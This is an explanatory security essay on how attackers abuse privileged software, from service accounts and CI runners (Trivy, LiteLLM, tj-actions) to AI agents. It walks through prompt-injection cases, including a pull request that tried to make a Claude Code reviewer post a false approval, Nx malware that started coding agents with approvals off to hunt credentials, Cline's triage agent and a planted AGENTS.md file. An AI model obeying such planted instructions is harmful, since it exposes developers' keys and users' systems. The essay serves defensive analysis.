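Organizations were slow to adopt tiered administration because it gives every senior administrator extra accounts, a second computer and more steps for jobs that used to take a minute. Its benefit is also hard to see, because success means that nothing happens.

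### Cutting back the service accounts

The first fix for service accounts dealt with their passwords. Microsoft introduced group managed service accounts in Windows Server 2012. Windows gives each one a 120-character password and changes it automatically, so nobody has to remember the password or notice that it is out of date. The password is also infeasible to crack by Kerberoasting in practice.

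These managed accounts don't work for services on machines that don't run Windows or for applications that don't fully support them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. One such application is Microsoft's Configuration Manager, which Guo recommends in the same guidance for installing security updates. In these cases, the agencies advise using a unique, unpredictable password of at least 30 characters. Guo was still urging companies to move to managed accounts more than a decade after they appeared.

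A better password also doesn't remove excess authority. If the nightly backup program has administrator rights it doesn't need, it will still have them after the company switches it to a managed account, and an attacker who takes over the machine it runs on may be able to use them without learning the password. A managed account lowers the attacker's chance of success but leaves the authority just as valuable. This is why the agencies also advise giving each service account only the privileges it needs and keeping it out of the domain administrators' group.

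Another approach is to reduce how long anyone has the authority. Standing access is permission that a person or program has all the time, even when not using it. Banks said that nobody had standing administrator rights at the payments company where he used to work. Employees requested the rights for a particular change and received them for a limited period. An administrator who needs the rights for two hours a week would then have them about 1% of the time, although a patient attacker could wait for those two hours.

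Banks thought that this system would have reduced the number of affected machines at Maersk from 55,000 to 400 or 500, a fall of about 99%. That is only a guess, made two years after the event about a policy he was then introducing, but the mechanism is plausible. If the administrator's rights had lapsed after the inventory, the credential that the malware found a day later would have been much less useful. By 2019, many parts of Maersk had no elevated privileges at all, and Banks said that the company was "working towards zero".

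Time limits on permissions work better for people than for programs. A backup program, for example, needs its permissions every night, when nobody is there to approve them. A company would have to grant them automatically, so an attacker who controlled the program would receive them too.

The simplest remedy is to delete what is no longer used. After the intrusion, Microsoft promised to bring its old systems up to current security standards immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". Fear of disruption had evidently held back such changes, even at a company that sells security software, until a foreign intelligence service broke in. By September 2024, Microsoft had removed about 730,000 unused applications from its cloud, along with 5.75 million inactive tenants, the separate areas a cloud provider sets aside for each organisation or project.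 Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives a figure of 1.4 million unused applications.

Those 1.4 million unused applications needed no permissions, so any they had were excess. Microsoft hasn't published how extensive those permissions were, and most of the applications may have had almost none, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one application with excess permissions. If Microsoft (2026) is right in its latest annual report that attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges and persistent access, its clean-up is not typical of its customers. The company still counts tiered administration among the best safeguards and now wants customers to manage the identities of AI agents with the same discipline.

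Some service accounts need great authority. A program that backs up an entire company has to be able to read almost everything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore put backup servers and their administrators in the top tier with the domain controllers, along with the service accounts that connect Active Directory to some other login systems. The right remedy depends on whether the authority is necessary. A company could have removed the test application's access without losing anything. But domain controllers, full backups, and the machines that build and publish its software need their authority, so the company has to guard them, which is easier when they have few other jobs.

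## Why do attackers go after the machines that build software (CI runners)?

A CI (continuous integration) runner is a machine that automatically builds, tests and publishes software. It holds powerful keys while running code that other people wrote, so it is harder to guard than a domain controller, which never has to open anything a stranger sends it. The CI runner is the closest precedent for an AI agent, which also handles strangers' material while holding its own permissions.

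### What a CI runner does

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine, which follows the instructions in the project's workflow file. One job compiles the program and tests it. Another publishes the new version to a registry such as PyPI, where Python programmers get packages, or installs it on cloud servers.

Publishing and installing both need credentials, which the project stores with GitHub and GitHub passes to the runner. GitHub also gives each job a temporary token for working with the project's own code. The runner's access resembles a service account's, but a stolen publishing key is more dangerous than a stolen backup account, which mainly endangers one company, because the thief can use the key to send code to everyone who installs the package.

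The runner also has to run code from outside. Anybody can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a "pull request", and the project usually tests the change before a maintainer reads it. Workflows also rely on plugins, which GitHub calls actions. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) studied 213,854 GitHub projects and found that 99.7% ran at least one outside plugin, and 97% ran one from a developer GitHub hadn't verified. A plugin had administrator rights on the runner and could read every key the workflow used, including keys meant for other steps.

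By default, GitHub withholds stored keys from jobs started by a stranger's pull request. But some chores, such as labelling pull requests, need the project's permissions, so GitHub offers a trigger that supplies them. The trigger is safe as long as the job never runs the stranger's code. If it does, the runner becomes a confused deputy, carrying out the stranger's instructions with the project's permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues found the trigger in 8,874 workflows, 1.9% of those they studied.

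An open-source project's workflow files are public, so an attacker can look for these workflows without access to the project's systems. The files include the names of the stored keys, but not the keys themselves, and the events that start each job. From these, an attacker can estimate how valuable a runner's permissions are and how likely they are to get them before attacking.

### Four attacks from 2020 to 2025

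In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian spies had taken over the system that built Orion, a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds. The system could produce updates that customers would trust, and the spies used it to add a backdoor while it compiled the program. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the spies exploited only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. They seem to have chosen their targets carefully only once they were inside, as at Microsoft in 2023.

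Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover, gave customers a script to run on their own CI runners. In early 2021, attackers altered the script to send them the keys it found on those machines. Nobody noticed the change for two months, and the attackers reportedly used the keys to enter hundreds of customers' networks.

CircleCI runs builds for other companies, so it stores their keys. In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a logged-in session, and the attackers used the engineer's access to copy customers' keys and tokens. In January 2023, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every key they had stored with it. Fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into their other systems by the time the company published its findings.

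In March 2025, attackers added malicious code to tj-actions/changed-files, a plugin that more than 23,000 workflows used, according to Orca Security (2026). The code wrote the runners' keys into their build logs, which anyone can read if the project is public. The security firm Endor Labs counted 218 projects that leaked keys this way. Most of the keys were GitHub's temporary tokens, which expire when the job ends.

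### An automated attacker

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began searching public projects for flawed workflows. Over ten days, it attacked at least seven projects, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

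In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) doubts that the attacks were fully autonomous. Some actions came seconds apart, too fast for a person, but the activity fell into working sessions and the choice of targets showed judgement. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and made the larger decisions while a language model carried out the attacks.

It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. Sharma says in one place that the account ran its code on the runners of at least four projects, and in another at least six. Cohen considers the Microsoft attack unconfirmed. At awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker stole a token with permission to change the project. The token expired after about an hour, and nobody has established whether the attacker used it before then.

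Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. Its runner held a token that also gave access to Aqua's other open-source projects. At least 33 workflows used this token, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), so a flaw in any one of them could expose all the projects. In under 45 minutes, the attacker made Trivy's project private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious version of its extension for code editors. The extension tried to get AI coding agents on developers' computers to collect credentials, though Cohen found no public sign that it succeeded.

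According to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026), a different account had probably taken the token a day earlier. A Trivy maintainer who examined the logs thought the same attacker was likely behind both accounts. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the vulnerable workflow in November 2025, three months before anyone attacked it.

One of the seven projects, ambient-code/platform, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review pull requests. The attacker's pull request replaced the agent's standing instructions with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. The model recognised the attack, refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried a subtler version, which the model also refused. Cohen calls this the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution.

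Two refusals by one model are weak evidence of how often such attacks fail. The agent's limited tools also protected the project. They let it only read pull requests, list issues and post comments, even though the workflow, against Anthropic's advice, let any GitHub user start a review and had permission to change the code. A fooled model still couldn't have altered the project, though it could presumably have posted the false approval.

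### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Aqua admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (Aqua Security, 2026) that it missed some, which left the attacker with working access. BoostSecurity suspects that Aqua never replaced the stolen token.

On 19 March, attackers used that access to take over Trivy again. Their malware carried the label TeamPCP, the name of a criminal group known for stealing cloud credentials. Aqua considers the group's involvement plausible but warns that the label could be false. It isn't clear whether the group carried out the February theft or got the access from somebody else.

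The attackers changed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub plugin to point to malicious code. Projects that requested the plugin by one of those labels received the malware without changing anything. The attackers also used aqua-bot, one of Aqua's service accounts, to start Trivy's normal release process, which built and published a malicious version of the scanner. The malware collected whatever keys it could find, and the usual scan still ran, so users saw the results they expected. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that scanners are dangerous targets because they need broad access to whatever they scan.

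The group used the stolen keys to reach other projects within days. On 20 March, it released a worm on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the worm infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute. On 23 March, the group used stolen credentials to hijack the plugin for KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that the plugin served malware for about four hours.

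The group reached LiteLLM on 24 March. Programmers use this package to connect their software to language models from many companies, and Trend Micro says they download it 3.4 million times a day. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of its build shared one environment, which contained long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere. One step ran Trivy without specifying a version. The compromised scanner could therefore read publishing keys it did not need, and the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The PyPI advisory that Openwall (2026) relayed also traces the exposed key to Trivy.

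Dholakia and Jaff say that the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says about three hours. The malware stole cloud credentials and keys for language-model services, among other things. Users noticed quickly because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. Trend Micro judges that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. LiteLLM was a victim because it ran Trivy and kept its publishing keys where Trivy could access them.

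Like Aqua, Checkmarx had trouble getting the attackers out. According to Checkmarx's timeline (2026), they copied data from its code repositories on 30 March, a week after the first attack. On 22 April, they used leftover credentials to publish malicious software again.

### Counting the victims

BoostSecurity says that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to Trivy's plugin, but a workflow was exposed only if it used one of the altered labels and ran during the roughly 12 hours when the plugin was malicious. GitGuardian found 474 public projects that ran the malicious code. It also found 1,705 PyPI packages whose settings meant they could have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. Both counts are lower bounds because they leave out private projects.

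Much larger numbers have circulated since. Qualysec's *Trivy Breach Cascades Into LiteLLM, Potentially Exposing Thousands of Organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK linked data from the campaign to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 records, but warns that these figures are not counts of confirmed victims or separate build systems. By early April, Hartman (2026), who tracked the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, had listed the AI company Mercor as the first victim to come forward.

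The European Commission is the best documented victim. It received the compromised Trivy through normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later, on 24 March. By then, the attackers had been able to take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The data related to the websites of up to 71 clients, including 42 parts of the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. On 28 March, an extortion gang called ShinyHunters published the data, which included names, email addresses and the text of some messages.

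CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the break-in came through Trivy, because the dates match, the attackers went after the same kind of credentials, and the Commission was running the compromised version at the time. The key also let its holder manage other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them, and the attackers didn't alter any websites. It is hard to see why a vulnerability scanner should have had access to that key.

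### Read-only defaults

Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows and classed 99.8% of them as over-privileged because they had permission to change the project's code as well as read it. The researchers drew their list of projects from activity up to July 2021, when GitHub gave every workflow this permission by default. Developers had set permissions themselves in only 900 workflows, and had limited only 62% of those to read-only access. The 99.8% figure therefore mostly reflects GitHub's default setting.

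The 99.8% figure also somewhat overstates how many workflows are over-privileged. A workflow that publishes releases may need write access to the project, and the researchers found their projects by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, which favours projects whose workflows write something. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and new personal projects, but existing ones kept their old settings. That August, Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) reported that some of the most popular projects were still managing their permissions badly. We therefore can't use the figure to say how many workflows are over-privileged now, although people still cite it in arguments about AI agents, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) does.

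A hijacked test job can't use a read-only token to change the project. But some jobs need write access, and GitHub sets permissions for a whole job, so every step in it gets them. In an example from *Granite* (2025), the tj-actions plugin gets permission to alter pull requests only because another step in the same job needs it. Making the token read-only also doesn't affect other keys the project has stored. Trivy's stolen token was one of these, so a read-only setting on GitHub's temporary token would not have protected it.

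### Separating jobs that handle outside code

A project can test strangers' code on a runner that holds no keys and publish from another runner that handles only approved code. Robinson (2026) recommended this in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, while hackerbot-claw was still active. This separation would have defeated most of the campaign. Cohen traces five of the attacker's seven techniques to the single mistake of giving a workflow elevated permissions while it ran a stranger's code.

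LiteLLM now plans to run its tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. If it had done this before March, the compromised scanner would not have found the publishing keys. Aqua says a similar separation protected its commercial products, which it builds on different systems with different keys. The commercial version also lags behind the open-source one, so the malicious release never reached it.

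Even when jobs are separated, material from strangers can get from one into another. In the Microsoft project, one workflow saved text the attacker had chosen, and a later step used it unsafely. Separation also doesn't protect a job that needs a credential and runs a compromised plugin. For example, a job that deploys software to the cloud needs a cloud credential, and every plugin in that job may be able to take it.

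The usual protection against a compromised plugin is to request it by the fingerprint of its exact code, because attackers can't move a fingerprint to different code as they can a version label. GitHub recommends this, but fewer than 2% of projects in the 2022 study did it. A fingerprint also doesn't help if the code it identifies is malicious. In March, Trivy's attackers changed its release workflow to request a plugin by the fingerprint of their own malicious copy, and the change looked like good security practice.

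Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before installing new versions of the packages they depend on. A one-day delay would have kept out both the malicious Trivy program and the malicious LiteLLM, because other people discovered them within hours. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes by a day, and it works only if somebody else installs or inspects the new version first.

### Short-lived tokens

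If Trivy's runner had held only tokens that expired after an hour, the February thieves could not have used them in March. Aqua would not have needed to find and replace every exposed credential, which both Aqua and Checkmarx got wrong under pressure. Most of the tokens leaked from tj-actions had expired, which suggests that this protection works in practice.

But an automated attacker can finish within an hour. In February, the thief was using Trivy's token 19 minutes after the malicious job ran, according to Sharma, and finished the attack in under 45 minutes. A one-hour token with the same permissions would have allowed all of it. The npm worm infected its 28 packages in less than a minute. Short-lived tokens therefore also need narrow permissions, and they don't help much if the attacker can stay on the runner and collect new ones.

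### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing applies the same idea to package registries. A project's maintainers tell PyPI which workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the project and workflow. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that lasts 15 minutes. The project no longer stores a publishing key, so a compromised scanner in another job has no key to steal.

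After the attack, LiteLLM began moving to trusted publishing, which would have stopped the thieves from publishing as they did, with a stolen key. Thieves had also taken publishing keys for Nx and Cline, two other developer tools, through flawed workflows.

But trusted publishing confirms only which workflow is publishing, not whether the code is safe. If attackers can change the approved workflow, or the code it builds, the registry will accept the result. On 19 March, Trivy's attackers used aqua-bot to start Aqua's release process, which logged in to the registries with Aqua's credentials and published the malware. Trusted publishing would not have stopped that. Neither would a signature showing that the release came from Aqua's build system; the malicious update that SolarWinds' customers received was also correctly signed.

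## Have attackers gone after AI agents for their permissions?

Attackers have stolen AI agents' credentials and made other people's agents work for them. But no one has confirmed that a criminal hijacked an agent to use its permissions in any of the attacks below, although the attack on the coding tool Cline may have come close.

News about attacks on agents mixes three kinds of evidence. A real attack shows what an adversary did and sometimes what they wanted. Malicious material caught early shows that an adversary tried. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not that any criminal considers it worth doing.

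Even in a real attack, the attackers may not be after the agent's permissions. They might want its skill, or only to use its name as a disguise. It helps to ask whether they would have attacked if the agent had no permissions, and whether they would have done the same to an ordinary program with the same permissions.

### The chat agent with access to Salesforce

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. It is more useful if it can work with a company's other systems, so many customers used OAuth tokens to give it access to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients.

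From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, hackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, including support cases, customer accounts and sales prospects (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys, which researchers in Google's threat intelligence group believe were their main aim. Support cases are a good place to look for passwords, presumably because customers send whatever they think will help solve their problem.

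On 9 August, the hackers also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not have reached the same companies' other accounts, because those had not given Drift access. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised.

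The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and that investigators considered the campaign opportunistic. Each customer had given one chat agent access to its own records, which may have seemed a modest risk, but the thieves found a single product with access to hundreds of companies' records.

The hackers clearly wanted Drift's permissions, since the chat agent would have been useless to them without its tokens. But Google's account describes no attempt to trick the model. The hackers used the tokens directly, and a calendar program with the same access would have served them just as well. Drift is therefore good evidence that attackers want the authority people give to agents, but no evidence that they prefer agents to other software.

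A smaller attack in October 2026 followed the same pattern, and again the attacker did not need to persuade a model of anything. LiteLLM, the company whose package criminals had poisoned in March, also offers a platform for running agents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker used an unrevoked master key to enter the platform on 10 October and took a GitHub token that the service held for its cloud agents.

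### Malware that asked the victims' own agents for help

Later in August 2025, attackers stole a publishing key for Nx, a popular tool for building software, and used it to release malicious versions. The malware collected passwords and tokens from developers' computers and posted them in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 of these repositories. About half of the credentials still worked when it checked.

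The malware also used coding agents, and the attack became known for this. It searched for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, started any it found with their usual requests for approval switched off, and prompted them to list files likely to interest a thief.

This usually failed. GitGuardian found that the malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems and got the list from only 95 (26%). Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the success rate at under a quarter. The agents' searches led to the theft of about 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, but these contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The full leak contained more than 2,000, so ordinary code seems to have stolen about 95% of the valid secrets.

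GitGuardian attributes much of the attackers' failure to the models, some of which explicitly refused to help collect credentials. Wiz's breakdown points to more mundane causes. Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases, but other agents failed because their accounts had run out of credit or they were set up incorrectly. Gemini's default settings, which confine it to its working folder, blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers reworded their request during the attack, and one new version led to more refusals.

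A coding agent on a laptop usually has the permissions of the developer who started it. The malware was already running with those permissions, so the agents could give it little extra access. But they could recognise a sensitive file without a programmer having to describe it in advance. The attackers used the agents for convenience, and mostly gained little from them.

The tokens that the malware collected by itself did far more damage. On 28 August, attackers began using them to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, containing 82,901 further secrets, of which 11,168 were valid. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories, but also reported that thousands of working credentials leaked in this second round.

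One victim of the Nx malware lost control of its cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes this to a group it calls UNC6426, which it treats as separate from the unknown group that released the malware. The malware stole an employee's GitHub token after the employee's code editor updated its Nx plugin. Within three days, UNC6426 had used that token to get into a service account, and then used the account to get a role that the company's automated build system used in Amazon's cloud. The role could create other roles, so the attackers used it to make themselves administrators. They read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal repositories public before the company cut off their access.

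The attackers did the harm with the build system's permissions, not an AI agent's. The malware had tried to use an AI tool on the employee's computer, but a stolen token, a service account and a role with too many permissions would have led to the same result on a computer with no AI on it.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, they added a second agent to the project's GitHub page to sort and answer bug reports. This triage agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on a GitHub runner. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and the report's title went directly into the model's instructions.

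The agent seemed to have little authority. It couldn't change Cline's code. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the code, which was public anyway, and write to bug reports. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan judged that the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service.

However, the triage agent could run commands on the runner, which shared a storage area with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. GitHub provides this storage so that jobs don't have to fetch the same components every time. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered components there for the nightly job to run, and that job held Cline's publishing keys. Those keys could also publish the normal versions of Cline. This is because two of the three places where Cline publishes its software tie a key to the publisher, and the third, npm,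 ties it to a package that both versions shared.

A review of the triage agent's permissions would therefore have missed the most dangerous thing about it, which was that its indirect authority extended to every developer who installed Cline's updates. A reviewer would have had to examine the agent and the nightly job together and notice that they shared storage.

Khan noticed the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and tried to message Cline's chief executive, without success. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes.

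Someone had probably already tampered with the shared storage. The nightly job had failed in a peculiar way between 31 January and 3 February, which Khan took as a sign of tampering, perhaps with a tool he had released himself. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working publishing keys for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all the keys.

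Cline later explained that its staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list that one. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. According to one of the accounts collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the program usually gets about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. The unauthorised version therefore seems to have reached nearly everybody who downloaded the program while it was up. Khan had feared that malware would reach millions of developers through Cline's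 editor extension, but Cline had properly replaced the extension's keys.

The only change in the new version was that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI assistant. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces the security advisory, which confirms that no other file in the package changed. Cline calls the addition "benign" and found no evidence of leaked data. "Benign" is a little generous, since OpenClaw is itself an agent, and people who never chose to install one are unlikely to have thought about what it should be allowed to do. But the software wasn't malicious, and nobody has reported a loss from it.

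Nobody has publicly identified the person who published the package or shown that they got the token through the triage agent. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says that the way in is unclear, and the AI Incident Database says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. The person who tampered with the storage, the one who wrote to Khan and the one who published the package may or may not be the same person, and Khan could not rule out that another researcher did the tampering. The motive is also unclear, because the publisher had the means to infect thousands of developers' computers but used it to give them free software.

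If the attacker got in through the triage agent, the goal was to get publishing keys, not the agent's own permissions. The agent was useful because it would read a stranger's message and could run commands one step away from those keys. Sorting bug reports doesn't require running commands, so the agent had more authority than it needed. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needs. The reviewing agent that defeated hackerbot-claw later the same month had similar limits.

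The nightly job was also at fault. Khan also advised that jobs with publishing keys should never take components from shared storage, and that test versions should have their own publishing identity. Either change would have protected the real releases, even if the triage agent had obeyed anyone who wrote to it.

### A counterfeit coding agent

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, carried a counterfeit of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) reports that the counterfeit collected details about users and their computers and tried to set up lasting remote access for the attacker. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

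The attacker used Claude Code's name to lure developers, presumably a good choice because so many of them want it. That doesn't mean the attacker wanted an agent's permissions. The counterfeit targeted the developer's computer, and a fake version of any popular extension could have done the same.

The start of the attack is more relevant to agents. Cursor keeps traces, which are records of what its coding agents did in past sessions. It had shared a limited set of them, mostly from 2025 and with users' permission, with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the access key, and the attacker used it to copy the traces. A small number still contained credentials.

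Those credentials let the attacker into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found old source code, support emails, summaries of conversations with coding agents, and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team. The attacker then used one of the credentials stolen from Cursor's internal systems to put the counterfeit extension in the marketplace.

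So the attacker benefited from what agents had been permitted to see without having to control one. When an agent comes across a password while working, a copy may remain in the trace. Taking away the agent's permissions afterwards doesn't delete that copy, and the password keeps working until somebody changes it. Cursor says that among users who hadn't switched on its privacy mode, fewer than 0.05% had any traces exposed. It also says that less than 0.01% of its customers had such credentials exposed, but the attacker needed only a few that worked.

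Cursor's app and official updates were not affected, because the company ships them from a separate system that the attacker never reached. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and blocked it.

### Traps that somebody found early

A file found on an office computer is the best evidence so far that somebody has set a trap for a working agent and that the agent walked into it. Coding agents look in the folder where they start for an instruction file, which a project's programmers can use to explain how they like things done. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Weizman and Samet, 22 October 2026) describes one such file, found in a customer's downloads folder, that instructed the agent to install a malicious package.

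According to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented installing a package as preparation for the user's task. An agent started in the Downloads folder tried to install it. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran (David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026).

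Nothing was lost, but Forever warns that an attacker could use this method to obtain passwords or run code of their choice on the employee's computer. The trap relied only on permission to install software, which nearly every coding agent needs, so whoever wrote the file probably wasn't looking for a particularly powerful agent. An instruction that works on any agent with that permission is closer to the cheap attack on ten thousand mailboxes than to the expensive one on a payment agent.

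Forever says in its subtitle that attackers are dropping these files into people's folders "from the web". The firm showed that a web page can do this, but it couldn't determine how the file it found on its customer's computer had got there. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever also sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement, and that nobody independent has checked the firm's figures.

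Criminals have also put malicious add-ons in marketplaces for AI agents. In early 2026, the security firm Koi examined 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw, the assistant later found in the Cline package, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. AI创业新闻's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that 335 of these used fake "prerequisites" to install a known program for stealing data from Apple computers.

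The 12% figure doesn't measure the chance of infection, because it counts an add-on that nobody installs the same as one with thousands of users. If one gang uploaded most of the 335, they are evidence that a few criminals were very active. The theft program also predates OpenClaw and steals from the computer, so the agent again seems to have been a way to reach people who had something else worth taking.

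### Demonstrations

Researchers get much higher success rates than the Nx attackers did. Khan tested the Cline flaw on his own copy of the project, and the model followed the planted instruction every time. In Forever's tests of its customer's trap, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was also vulnerable to a similar file.

The difference from the 26% in the Nx attack isn't surprising. Khan knew exactly how Cline had set up its agent, and Forever ran its tests on working agents. The Nx malware landed on strangers' computers, where the agent might have no credit or be unable to leave its folder, and it asked fairly openly for things a thief would want. The models and requests also differed, so the gap doesn't show that agents are three or four times safer outside the laboratory. But a success rate from a demonstration doesn't account for what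 has to happen before the model reads the attacker's words.

Suppose that a website leaves a trap in the downloads folders of 10,000 visitors, and that one visitor in 100 later starts a coding agent there. (Both numbers are invented.) With a 90% success rate, the attacker would hijack 90 agents, or 0.9% of the visitors. That may still be worthwhile if the trap takes almost no effort to set. But 0.9% is far below 90%, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower, because it depends mostly on how often people start coding agents in their downloads folders, which few people have measured.

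Forever reported that about half of its customers had started a coding agent in the downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there. But these customers are companies, and a company counts toward that half whether one employee did this or a hundred did.

### How often does this happen?

To estimate how often attackers hijack agents, we would need to know how many agents are in use, how many attempts attackers make and how many succeed. The cases above give us almost none of this information. Most of the published numbers describe how many people or organisations an attack might have affected rather than how many it harmed.

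| Case | Published number | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | more than 700 | organisations potentially affected | how many lost data, and how many of the stolen passwords worked |
| Nx | 2,349 | distinct secrets in the first leak | how many of them anyone used |
| Cline | about 4,000 | downloads | how many people, since automated systems download packages too |
| Cursor | at most 5,000 | users who requested the counterfeit | how many computers the attacker could enter |
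| OpenClaw's add-ons | 341 | malicious add-ons | how many people installed one |

Confirmed losses are far fewer. The Drift and Nx thieves took large amounts of data, and UNC6426 destroyed part of a company's cloud systems. But in none of these cases is an attacker confirmed to have stolen money through a hijacked agent, or to have gotten an agent to approve a fraudulent payment, as in the procurement scenario. When attackers wanted an agent's authority and could get at its credentials, they took the credentials. This is unsurprising, because stolen credentials are more reliable than a hijacked model.

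Security firms produced much of this evidence. Forever, Koi, Wiz and GitGuardian all sell protection, so they have reason to make the danger look large. Even accurate reports can give a distorted picture, because a firm that watches thousands of uneventful sessions and one attempted hijack will publish an article about the hijack. An AI angle also helps an old kind of attack get noticed, which may be why so much was written about the part of the Nx malware that mostly failed.

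Other biases make the danger look smaller than it is. A company that loses money through its own agent has little reason to announce it, and may not know it happened. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations that had lost data in the Nx attack, the vast majority said it was the first they had heard of it, even though their secrets were on public web pages. If somebody hijacked a procurement agent, the company might mistake the loss for ordinary supplier fraud.

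Security firms probably exaggerate how common attempts are, because their products detect attempts. Successful hijacks are more likely to go uncounted, especially quiet ones involving money or espionage. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The lack of confirmed thefts through hijacked agents is therefore some evidence that such thefts are rare, but not strong evidence.

The number of known thefts also depends on how many powerful agents exist. Ten thefts a year from 10 million agents that read mailboxes would be a rate of one in a million. One theft a year from 500 agents that approve payments would be a rate of one in 500, but would add only one case to the public record. If few companies have given their agents that much authority so far, attackers have had few chances to show how much they want it.

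## What makes an agent different from earlier privileged software?

Like domain controllers, service accounts and CI runners, AI agents have permissions that attackers want. Much of what security engineers learned from those older systems therefore applies to agents, but agents differ in some ways.

| | Domain controller | Service account | CI runner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it input? | Any computer on the network, in fixed formats | Usually only the program that uses it | Anyone who can propose a change, and the makers of its plugins | Anyone whose emails, web pages or files it reads |
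| Are its tasks fixed? | Yes | Yes | The steps are, but the code it runs isn't | No, it chooses its steps as it works |
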